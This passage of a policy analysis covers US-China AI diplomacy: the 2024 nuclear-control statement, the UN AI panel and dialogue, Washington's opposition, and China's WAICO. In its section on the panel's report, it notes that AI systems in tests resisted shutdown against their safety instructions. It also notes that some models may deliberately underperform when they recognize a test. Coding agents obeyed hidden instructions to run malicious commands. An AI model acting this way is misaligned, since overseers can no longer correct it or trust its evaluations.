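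Han and Yang's official Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua ties human control of nuclear use more closely to AI than the American readout or the English version of the main Chinese readout does. In a single sentence, the presidents confirm the need for cooperation on AI and add that human control of nuclear use "should" continue. That sentence begins with talks on "AI governance", where the English versions have only "AI". The two readouts put the nuclear clause in a separate sentence that does not mention AI, so only the surrounding text connects them. The spokesperson's overview joins the clause to the passage on military AI, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) makes the link explicit by adding the words "instead of AI".

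The larger difference concerns safety. The spokesperson's overview shows that China endorsed the passages on AI risk and military AI, but it left them out of the readout that state media carried, much as it had left risk and safety out of its readout a year earlier. The two main readouts alone would therefore suggest that China had accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons and refused the rest. The military passage was not much of a concession, because it closely follows the one sentence on military AI in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

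Both governments also mentioned that they had co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly. The two resolutions gave the presidents earlier agreements to build on, even though both excluded military AI.

### How far the nuclear statement reaches

The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Before a president makes that decision, sensors pick up what may be missiles, analysts judge whether the warning is real, and officers draw up options for a response. AI could assist or replace people at each of these steps without contradicting the statement. If a faulty system reported an attack and left a president ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but would rely on the system's report. The two governments did not define "control", mention systems for conventional or cyber attack, or offer each other any way to check what either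 had built into its command systems.

Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that banning AI from all those steps would be unrealistic. He thinks AI may also bring benefits there, which both sides should consider. He suggests dividing nuclear decisions into stages and looking for limits that both sides could accept at each one. He does not expect much openness soon, because nuclear forces are among the things governments guard most closely and neither side trusts the other.

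Sun nevertheless considers the statement a "clear red line", and Nover writes in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that Biden had won "a big victory". Their case rests partly on how long Washington had been asking China for such a commitment. The United States had made the commitment on its own in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official urged China to match it, RSIS noted. China had about 500 warheads at the time, against 3,708 in the American stockpile, but its arsenal was growing fast. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a document from a Seoul conference that, by the reporter's description, ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Asked how Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

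MacCarthy and Schonander give the agreement less weight. They argue that each government wanted to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons for its own reasons and would have done so whatever the other decided. In their view, the negotiations settled only when and where to announce the policy. Sullivan came close to conceding this when he said that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. The long-term danger he described was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in the field.

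The statement set an agreed limit that probably required neither side to give anything up, and it is hard to argue that it made nuclear war less likely in 2024. Its practical use was to provide wording that others could adopt or extend. Sun proposes that the two countries ask Britain, France and Russia to accept the same principle and then take it to the UN, where the General Assembly has since voted on AI in nuclear command systems.

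### Would it have happened without APEC?

Biden and Xi met in person only three times as presidents, in Bali, Woodside and Lima, according to the White House's *Statement from Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre on the Meeting* (2024). The first meeting took place around a summit of the G20, a group of large economies, and the other two around APEC summits. Neither president travelled to the other's capital. Such a visit exposes a leader to criticism at home for courting a rival, whereas a president attending a regional summit already has another reason to be there.

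Beijing did not want anyone to see the Woodside summit as a by-product of APEC. In *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the foreign minister calls it a "standalone meeting" at Biden's invitation, different from the usual bilateral meetings on APEC's sidelines. The preparation lends his description some support. Wang counted more than 20 results, some of which the two governments had delivered before the presidents met. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), Biden also credited several months of high-level diplomacy.

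APEC itself contributed a date that neither government could move. Without a deadline, officials can put off a difficult subject for months. Once their presidents are due to meet on a known day, they need something to announce, and an offer that has been sitting in a ministry reaches someone with the authority to accept it. Hass described this effect when Trump and Xi promised new AI talks in May 2026, with another meeting planned for September. By raising the subject publicly, Hass argued, they had created an expectation of progress between the two meetings.

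The events of 2023 and 2024 fit this explanation. Both understandings came at leaders' meetings, while the Geneva talks, which had no summit soon after them, produced none. But three events are too few to prove much, and Geneva had other problems. Lima also had a second deadline besides APEC, because Biden had two months left in office and a Chinese concession to him would soon have lost its value.

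APEC probably mattered more to the 2023 agreement at Woodside than to the 2024 agreement in Lima. Xi did not attend the G20 summit in New Delhi in September 2023, so the APEC summit in San Francisco was the only major one that year where he and Biden could meet. Without it, they would have needed a special visit or a telephone call, and the AI talks would probably have started later, if at all. In 2024, both men went on from Lima to the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro, where they could have made the same statement two days later.

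A summit date has less influence on governments once the summit is over. When asked in Lima whether Trump would carry out the understanding on AI, Sullivan said "No, obviously not", meaning that he had received no assurances. But according to the main Chinese readout, the two governments were supporting each other's bids to host summits in 2026, China for APEC and the United States for the G20. That gave Xi and Biden's successor two more occasions to meet.

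## The UN scientific panel and Washington's opposition, 2025-2026

Governments had promised a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue in the Global Digital Compact. Negotiations on both began on 17 January 2025, according to the timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Donald Trump returned to office three days later. His administration let the General Assembly create both bodies that August, but six months later it urged other countries to vote against the panel's proposed members.

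### Resolution 79/325

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* describes the position as unpaid. The Secretary-General publishes the criteria, invites applications and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints. He must seek expertise in AI and related fields, a balance of regions and sexes, and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. He must also give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as an employer, and UN employees may not serve.

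The limit on nationality allows the United States and China at most two of the 40 seats each. It matters most to these two countries because a list based on expertise alone would probably include many people from both.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their independence, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The Assembly did not specify which interests would disqualify someone or whether the disclosures would be public.

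The panel's main output is an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members could report, for example, that safeguards often fail to stop AI models from helping people make pathogens, but they could not tell governments to ban those models. They may also issue shorter briefs on particular subjects. Their task is to synthesize and analyse existing research. They have no mandate to test models and no right to demand data from companies or governments, so they will probably not learn of a dangerous result that a laboratory keeps secret.

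The panel and the dialogue are limited to "the non-military domain". The Assembly did not explain how to treat a system with both civilian and military uses, such as a model that finds flaws in software. During the negotiations, the digital-rights organization GPD warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the limit could exclude many such systems.

The two bodies have no budget of their own. The UN supports them from existing resources. Governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Assembly can reconsider the bodies' terms of reference when it reviews the Compact, in the session that begins in September 2027. The first members' terms run until February 2029.

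The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. Governments do not negotiate this summary, so it does not bind them. Only the 2027 co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" for use in the review of the Compact.

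The Assembly's list of subjects for the dialogue includes safe, secure and trustworthy AI, human rights, and open-source models. It omits voluntary reporting of serious AI incidents, which the High-level Advisory Body had suggested a year earlier.

### What the negotiators fought over

The hardest question was how much control governments would have over the panel. The Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries, negotiated jointly with China and wanted governments to be part of the panel. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered on 19 February, proposed a structure like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect a bureau, and independent scientists would staff the working groups. The panel could also commission studies where research was lacking, particularly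 on developing countries.

On 14 March the G77 rejected the idea of a selection committee for the experts and asked for fellowships or training programmes. It also wanted a separate government track in the dialogue, where states would discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards. It said the dialogue should produce results such as policy recommendations and "shared governance frameworks".

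China made these demands as part of the bloc, so it is unclear from the statements which ones Beijing cared about most. The demands do fit China's requests since 2023 that governments make the decisions and that the UN help poorer countries obtain AI.

Oweke represented the developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence, while governments widely agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies.

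The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who led the talks, tried several arrangements. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), both from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarize the March and May versions. The UN published the later versions.

| Version (2025) | Who would choose the experts | What governments would agree on AI governance |
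|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts, and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers | Nothing; the co-chairs would write a summary |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General | A declaration adopted by the Assembly |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A chapter in the review of the Compact |
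| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two experts per nationality | An Assembly resolution before the review |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, with at most two per affiliation but no limit on nationality | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | The same, with both limits | "Common understandings" |

The first revision came closest to what the G77 wanted. It included a Plenary on AI, a new body under the Assembly that would meet twice a year and give the panel its views. By 4 June the plenary had been removed, and GPD reported that the G77 and China could not support the new text.

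They did better on development. In the UN (2025) draft of 4 June, the only mention of development in the dialogue's subjects was the phrase "capacity gaps". The UN (2025) draft of 24 June expanded this into a passage on computing power and skills for developing countries, added open-source AI to the subjects, and included a new paragraph on capacity-building.

On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), placed a fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a government objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. A government presumably objected, because the final resolution differs from that draft (UN, 2025). Negotiators restored the limit on nationality and the promise to consider governments' nominees, and replaced the declaration with the weaker "common understandings".

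When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the G77 said it had shown considerable flexibility but would not compromise on its core priorities, above all capacity-building.

The final text left out some ideas that mattered for AI safety. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), an outline of governments' suggestions from February, had the panel scan for future developments and offer "early warnings" about fast-moving AI technologies. The zero draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce, ICC (2025), reproduced with its comments, listed "capabilities" among the things to assess. Under the final text, the panel assesses opportunities, risks and impacts. The Assembly did not ask it to assess capabilities or give early warnings, though its members can hardly judge a model's risks without looking at what it can do, and they could use a brief to give a warning.

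The defeat of the plenary had advantages and disadvantages for US-China coordination. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which slows the work and lets each of them try to soften the findings. But a government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown it. Without a plenary, neither Washington nor Beijing can hold up the AI panel's reports, but neither has to accept their findings.

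### Washington changes sides

The American position changed soon after Trump took office. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a closing statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

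The Assembly created the panel on 26 August without a vote. The United States did not demand one, although it was willing to stand alone on another text at the same meeting. According to the UN, it called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said that the consensus on the AI resolution "sends a strong signal to the world" about the UN's relevance.

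The United States voiced open opposition a month later. On 23 September Trump told the General Assembly that the UN mostly wrote strongly worded letters and did not follow them up, though he also hoped it could help with an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. The next day Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". On 25 September the President of the General Assembly opened the meeting that launched the Global Dialogue (Baerbock 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*).

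The Biden administration had also shown no interest in a powerful UN body for AI, but it had used the UN to win support for American ideas about safe AI. Under Trump, American officials presented the UN itself as the danger.

### The vote to appoint the panel

António Guterres announced on 4 February 2026 that he had submitted his list of 40 names, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. The Assembly took up the list eight days later. It often makes such appointments without a vote, and minutes earlier it had filled two seats on the UN's Joint Inspection Unit that way, one of them with an American. This time the United States asked for a recorded vote on the whole list.

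The UN (2026) reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part.

The UN General Assembly founded the panel in August 2025 by a resolution it records as adopted without a vote. The February vote decided only who would sit on it. If that vote had failed, the panel would still have existed, but without members, and Guterres would have had to propose other people. Some news reports confused the February vote with the creation of the panel. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* described it as a vote to approve the panel and named Guterres as its founder.

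The American representative, whom Euronews (2026) names as Lauren Lovelace, objected to both the list and the panel's existence. According to an automatic transcript in the UN's *General Assembly* (2026), she called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. She also complained that the selection had happened behind closed doors, on a short timetable and without enough consultation with governments and UN agencies.

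Her complaint about procedure was partly fair. Governments had little more than a week to study 40 names and could not accept some and reject others. But the UN had invited applications publicly and received more than 2,600. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that UN agencies were too little involved.

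Other governments used their speeches to tell the panel what they expected of it:

- Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, supported the list and regretted the vote. Mexico also regretted it.
- China, in its own name, wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Iran asked it to hear the voice of developing countries.
- The European Union stressed scientific excellence and independence. Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland were among the countries that joined its statement.
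- Britain asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and settle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.
- Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert whom Russia had nominated. It alleged that he had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

Kratsios repeated the American position at an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February, saying that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration, as did China. The administration could evidently accept a general text on AI that created no permanent body.

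### The case against UN governance of AI

Between the Paris and New Delhi AI summits, American officials gave five reasons for their position. They said that AI policy belongs to sovereign states, that authoritarian governments may capture international bodies, that such bodies are slow and bureaucratic, that their rules would hold back innovation, and that like-minded countries can do the work better.

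Lovelace told the Assembly that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The resolution gives the UN no such power, since the panel cannot prescribe policy and the Assembly that receives its reports cannot impose one. A stronger version of the objection is that American companies might one day face foreign laws based on a UN report. The Assembly encouraged UN agencies to consider the panel's work, and governments are due to seek common understandings in 2027. The G77 has asked for government-led work on standards, and its 134 members could win a two-thirds majority in the Assembly if they all voted together. But any such law would be the decision of another sovereign state, which could pass it without the UN.

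Lovelace also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". This worry has some basis in the record of the negotiations, since a government plenary and an elected bureau would have given Beijing a role in running the panel, but China and its partners got neither. Chinese citizens can hold no more than two seats, while Euronews counts twelve members from Europe, including one from Russia and one from Turkey.

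The rule that members serve in a personal capacity offers less protection to experts who live under authoritarian governments, since they may be punished for displeasing those governments. Companies might also influence the panel. According to Oweke, four members work mainly for big American technology firms, and he doubts that governments can shield the panel from the industry. He also points out that the Assembly left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that by July the panel had still not made clear how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Better rules would reduce the risk of capture by governments and by companies. Britain asked for such rules, while the United States asked other countries to reject the whole list of panel members.

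The criticism that the panel is slow is more convincing. Kratsios warned in New Delhi that AI would not bring a better future under bureaucracies and centralized control, and Lovelace doubted that the panel could be "effective or constructive". Almost seventeen months passed between the promise of a panel and the appointment of its members. Once appointed, the panel could work faster than similar bodies. Oweke notes that an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, whereas the AI panel has to report every year and can publish briefs in between. This faster schedule gives outside experts less time to find mistakes. A yearly report is frequent enough to give governments a common account of the evidence, but not to give them urgent warnings.

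Lovelace accused the UN of trying to "regulate or stifle" the technology. A panel that reviews published research places very little burden on an AI company, since it cannot license a model, delay a release or impose a fine. Any real burden would come from national laws that cite its findings, and whether those laws were wasteful would depend on the quality of the evidence and how governments used it. At least part of the industry chose to help shape the panel and the dialogue. CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, welcomed the chance to comment on the zero draft and offered principles for making both bodies more flexible and useful.

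The last American premise is that "like-minded nations" should set the standards together. Lovelace linked this to a programme for exporting American AI, backed by government finance, which she presented as a way for other countries to strengthen their sovereignty. The preference for like-minded nations is reasonable for most AI policy, because allies can share information they would not show a rival. For limits on frontier AI, the problem is that such a group would leave out China, as most existing small groups do. Many of the allies Washington would want in the group also disagreed with it about the UN. Britain welcomed the panel's members, and Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined the European statement in favour of the panel.

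Brookings reports that the White House still sent a representative to the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in its science and technology office, spoke there about AI adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty.

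## The first panel report and the Geneva dialogue, 2026

The Scientific Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. Five days later, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, where delegates received copies of the report. It gave governments a shared account of AI's risks that American and Chinese scientists had helped to write. The governments negotiated nothing over the next two days, and the points of agreement that the organizers listed afterwards have little to do with the most serious of those risks.

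### How the panel wrote its report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chaired the panel. Ressa told the delegates that the 40 members had been strangers in February and that the writing took about six weeks, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The members worked in seven groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two members from the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two from China, Haitao Song and Jian Wang. The rules allow at most two from either country.

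The panel had six weeks, which was enough time to collect published research but not to do much else. Its report cites the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that Bengio also leads, for several of its main points on safety. The members' own contribution was to judge which findings were solid enough to put before every government.

### Capabilities and safeguards

The panel's first finding is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. Its evidence on speed comes mostly from benchmarks, which are standard problem sets used to compare models. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cites a study in which the length of certain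 software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It adds that AI remains unreliable on facts, on long, multi-step projects and in most of the world's languages.

The panel itself explains why benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they look. A model may have memorized the answers during training, which makes it look more capable than it is. Once models score close to 100% on a test, their scores no longer show which is more capable. Some models can also recognize a test and might then deliberately perform below their real ability, whether or not a person told them to. This is worse for safety than memorization because a dangerous skill could go unnoticed.

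Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel writes that without independent testing like that done on drugs and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some developers have held back models that crossed their own danger thresholds, but nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds. The panel describes partial remedies, including tests in realistic settings, giving trusted evaluators deeper access to a model's internal workings, and incident reports after release.

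The panel covered capabilities at this length although governments had dropped the word from its mandate in 2025.

### Who can build AI, and who can test it

In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in all other countries 13, according to figures the panel cites. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%, so an agreement between the two governments would cover 90% of that computing power.

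The panel argues that access to AI products does not close this gap, because a country can use foreign AI without being able to inspect, test or adapt it. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the experts to assess frontier models. Safeguards are also less likely to prevent unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which at least 7 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

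Capacity-building and safety overlap here, although they often compete for attention at the UN. A government that can test a model in its own languages may catch failures that an American or Chinese laboratory would miss. It still could not see what happens inside those laboratories before a release, and much of the panel's concern about frontier AI is about that stage.

### Loss of control and misuse

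The panel writes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, such systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, though it is harder to establish how often they would do so in ordinary use. The panel also sees growing evidence that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, already disobey instructions. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it does not estimate how likely this is.

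The evidence on hacking is more concrete. In the spring of 2026, an advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. With help from such models, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Attackers can also use this ability to find flaws, and Ressa told the delegates that nobody in the room could guarantee whether attackers or defenders would win. AI agents are also easy targets. In one set of experiments, instructions hidden in documents and code got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

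The Firefox figures come from Mozilla, which makes the browser, and the panel cites the AI company Anthropic for other parts of this account. The panel had just complained that the world depends on what developers choose to disclose, but it relied on such disclosures itself because it has no right to demand data.

The panel was much less sure about biological weapons. It wrote that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to make and use dangerous organisms, but it listed the extent of the risk among the questions it could not yet answer with confidence. It also treated military chemical and biological risks as outside its mandate.

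### What forty people could agree on

A disclaimer at the front describes the text as a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained in Geneva that the members sought middle ground instead of moving toward the most alarming claim, and that they demanded the most evidence for the most contested findings.

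This method makes the warnings harder to dismiss as the view of one faction, but it hides where the members differ. They do report conflicting research, such as an American study that found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI and a Danish one that found almost no effect. But they do not attach dissenting notes or rate their confidence in each finding, so a reader cannot tell whether the Chinese and American members see the danger of losing control of AI in the same way. That would be useful for both governments to know. Anonymity may also have made it easier for some members to agree to strong wording.

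Speaking for himself, Bengio went further than the report. He told the delegates that commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the direction of AI, that in his opinion this path is "seriously dangerous", and that governments "need to wake up". He also said that the panel makes no specific policy recommendations and that this was the delegates' job. But parts of the report come close to recommending policy. The members write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and they call a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". An American official who already suspected the UN of overreach could quote that line in support.

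The panel has not yet published its first comprehensive report. The United Nations (2026) announced on 1 July that the report would follow in 2027, and in November *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the United Nations' page for the next dialogue, still listed it as forthcoming. Meanwhile, the panel plans short briefs on particular subjects. Its examples include the environment, child safety, financial markets and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not loss of control or hacking, though it says the list is open.

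### Two days in Geneva

Two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, co-chaired the dialogue. Consultations had been going on since January, IT-Online reported, and the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. They arranged the meeting around four themes: the opportunities and wider effects of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

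Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 people. The higher headcount may include people who registered but didn't attend, since a UN official said at the opening that more than 4,000 had registered.

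António Guterres put safety first among his four priorities. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also proposed a pledge that no company would release an AI system accessible to children without testing it for child safety. He said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network, and that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a global AI fund. The dialogue is limited to civilian AI, but he repeated in his speech his call for a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control.

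Annalena Baerbock, President of the General Assembly, seemed to be answering Washington when she addressed "anyone who's questioning whether the UN is acting within its mandate". She pointed to the passage in the UN Charter on solving international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems through cooperation. That is a fair legal answer to the charge of overreach, since the Geneva meeting was only a discussion.

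López and Tammsaar later published a summary. The UN's digital office sets out the four "areas of emerging convergence" they observed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, so investment and cooperation are essential.
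- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform".

These are only the co-chairs' observations. No government promised money, a law or a test, and none has to accept that it converged with the others. The four areas also include nothing specific to frontier AI, such as common tests, incident warnings or loss of control, although the United Nations' recording *Thematic discussion 3* shows that delegates spent almost three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on the second day. The co-chairs were looking for agreement and may have found too little on these subjects, or they may have preferred points nobody would object to.

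### China and the United States in the room

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke about AI divides on the first day. He said that all parties should uphold the UN as the "main channel" and focus on capacity-building, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as countries' right to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides". He also invited everyone to that month's AI conference in China. The week after his speech, China launched its own AI organization in Shanghai.

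Jia's definition of sovereignty suits a country that sells AI, because it protects a buyer's choice of supplier. He was objecting to pressure on third countries to avoid Chinese technology. Lauren Lovelace had made a similar appeal on behalf of American exports in February. But the panel's members write that a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over its own standards and safeguards, whoever the supplier is.

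Open models, which anyone can download, reduce this dependence because the user can keep data at home and the producer cannot withdraw access. The panel credits Chinese developers, including the makers of Qwen and DeepSeek, with giving such models a strong push. But it rates developers' ability to prevent misuse of these models as "almost none". The ministry's account of Jia's speech does not mention this problem.

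The American government had little interest in the UN as a main channel. In late June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected the idea of a global framework for AI. The White House still sent its adviser Katie Strickland, who spoke in Geneva about adoption, growth and liberty. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* had suggested, after the dialogue's launch in September 2025, that American opposition cast doubt on the dialogue's future. Washington risked little by attending, and its presence at least helped keep the meeting universal.

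The two governments therefore disagreed about the UN's role but said similar things about AI's benefits. Jia wanted the UN to help other countries obtain AI, while Strickland wanted those countries to adopt it and prosper. Neither is known to have offered the other anything in Geneva on tests, warnings or limits, although the panel had just given them a common text to start from.

China was more active in technical work later that week at the AI for Good summit, a separate event run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads an ITU effort to turn a standard for benchmarking AI models into a working test system. A security strategist at an American company, who chairs an ITU study group, complained on stage that Western executives no longer know what the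 ITU is. If those executives stay away, Chinese institutions will have more say over what the tests measure, and American laboratories will have less reason to accept the results.

### Complaints from civil society

CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarizes a joint assessment of the dialogue by five coalitions of campaigners. The coalitions had two kinds of complaint, one of which was about who could take part. They asked for speaking slots in the plenary, visa help for people from poorer countries, at least two weeks' notice for speakers, and a way for anyone who didn't get to speak to contribute.

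The other concerned substance. The coalitions wanted the co-chairs' summary to include red lines against mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The co-chairs included none of these in their four areas of convergence. The red line on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would have brought the dialogue closer to an agreed limit on frontier AI than anything they listed. The one on lethal uses would have conflicted with the exclusion of military AI.

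The organizers answered only in general terms. At the opening, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said that inclusion was not a box to tick and that his office would keep working on it. Tammsaar met campaigners, academics and companies at an event in Geneva that the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) places immediately after the dialogue. He described the dialogue as a process in three phases, with the summary and follow-up still to come. This gave the campaigners a reason to keep sending proposals, but no guarantee of a place on the speakers' list or any say over the text.

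In a sharper protest that week, campaigners and academics wrote an open letter objecting that the AI for Good Global Commission, a new group of political leaders and company executives, had no members from civil society or universities. The American and Chinese governments are also absent from the commission, Stokel-Walker notes, but both attended the dialogue.

### New York, May 2027

The second dialogue is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Gill's office takes over organizing from the ITU and UNESCO.

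Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, who could describe convergence as they saw it. Williams and Cha must seek the "common understandings" that governments are meant to bring to the review of the Global Digital Compact, and governments must say that they share these understandings. The United States would then have to decide whether to argue over the wording, stand aside or object, and China would have to decide which of its demands matter most to it.

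The panel's first comprehensive report should be their best starting material, and the UN intends to have it ready for the session. In Geneva, delegates had five days to read the preliminary version before they met. If the full report arrives weeks before the session, they could at least ask their own experts which findings those experts accept.

Because the dialogue is moving to New York, foreign participants will need permission to enter the United States. The campaigners' request for help with visas now depends partly on a government that opposes the dialogue's purpose. Stokel-Walker also asked Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, about the chances of an AI treaty before the delegates meet again, and she called it "difficult".

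## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai. This was a month before the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, ten days after the dialogue first met in Geneva. The United States did not sign, so any help WAICO gives to US-China coordination has to be indirect.

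### From a proposal to a treaty

Beijing presented the organization as help for developing countries. CGTN described it as a response to the Global South's wish to close the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not.

Xi Jinping first spoke publicly about the proposal on 1 November 2025, at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He told the other leaders that WAICO could set governance rules, boost cooperation and make AI a "public good for the international community". Donald Trump had met Xi in South Korea but flew home before the leaders' meeting. APEC could not have founded the organization without US consent, but the summit let Xi recruit members. Six of APEC's 21 economies have since signed, including China and the forum's next host, Vietnam.

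Chinese officials said in June 2026 that they were stepping up preparations for the organization, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's AI ministry accepted public comments on its plan to sign the founding agreement until the day before the ceremony. The ministry said up to 50 states were taking part at that stage, according to Kazinform's *Казахстан планирует подписать соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). If that figure is right, about 20 of them were not ready to sign in July.

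### What the members agreed

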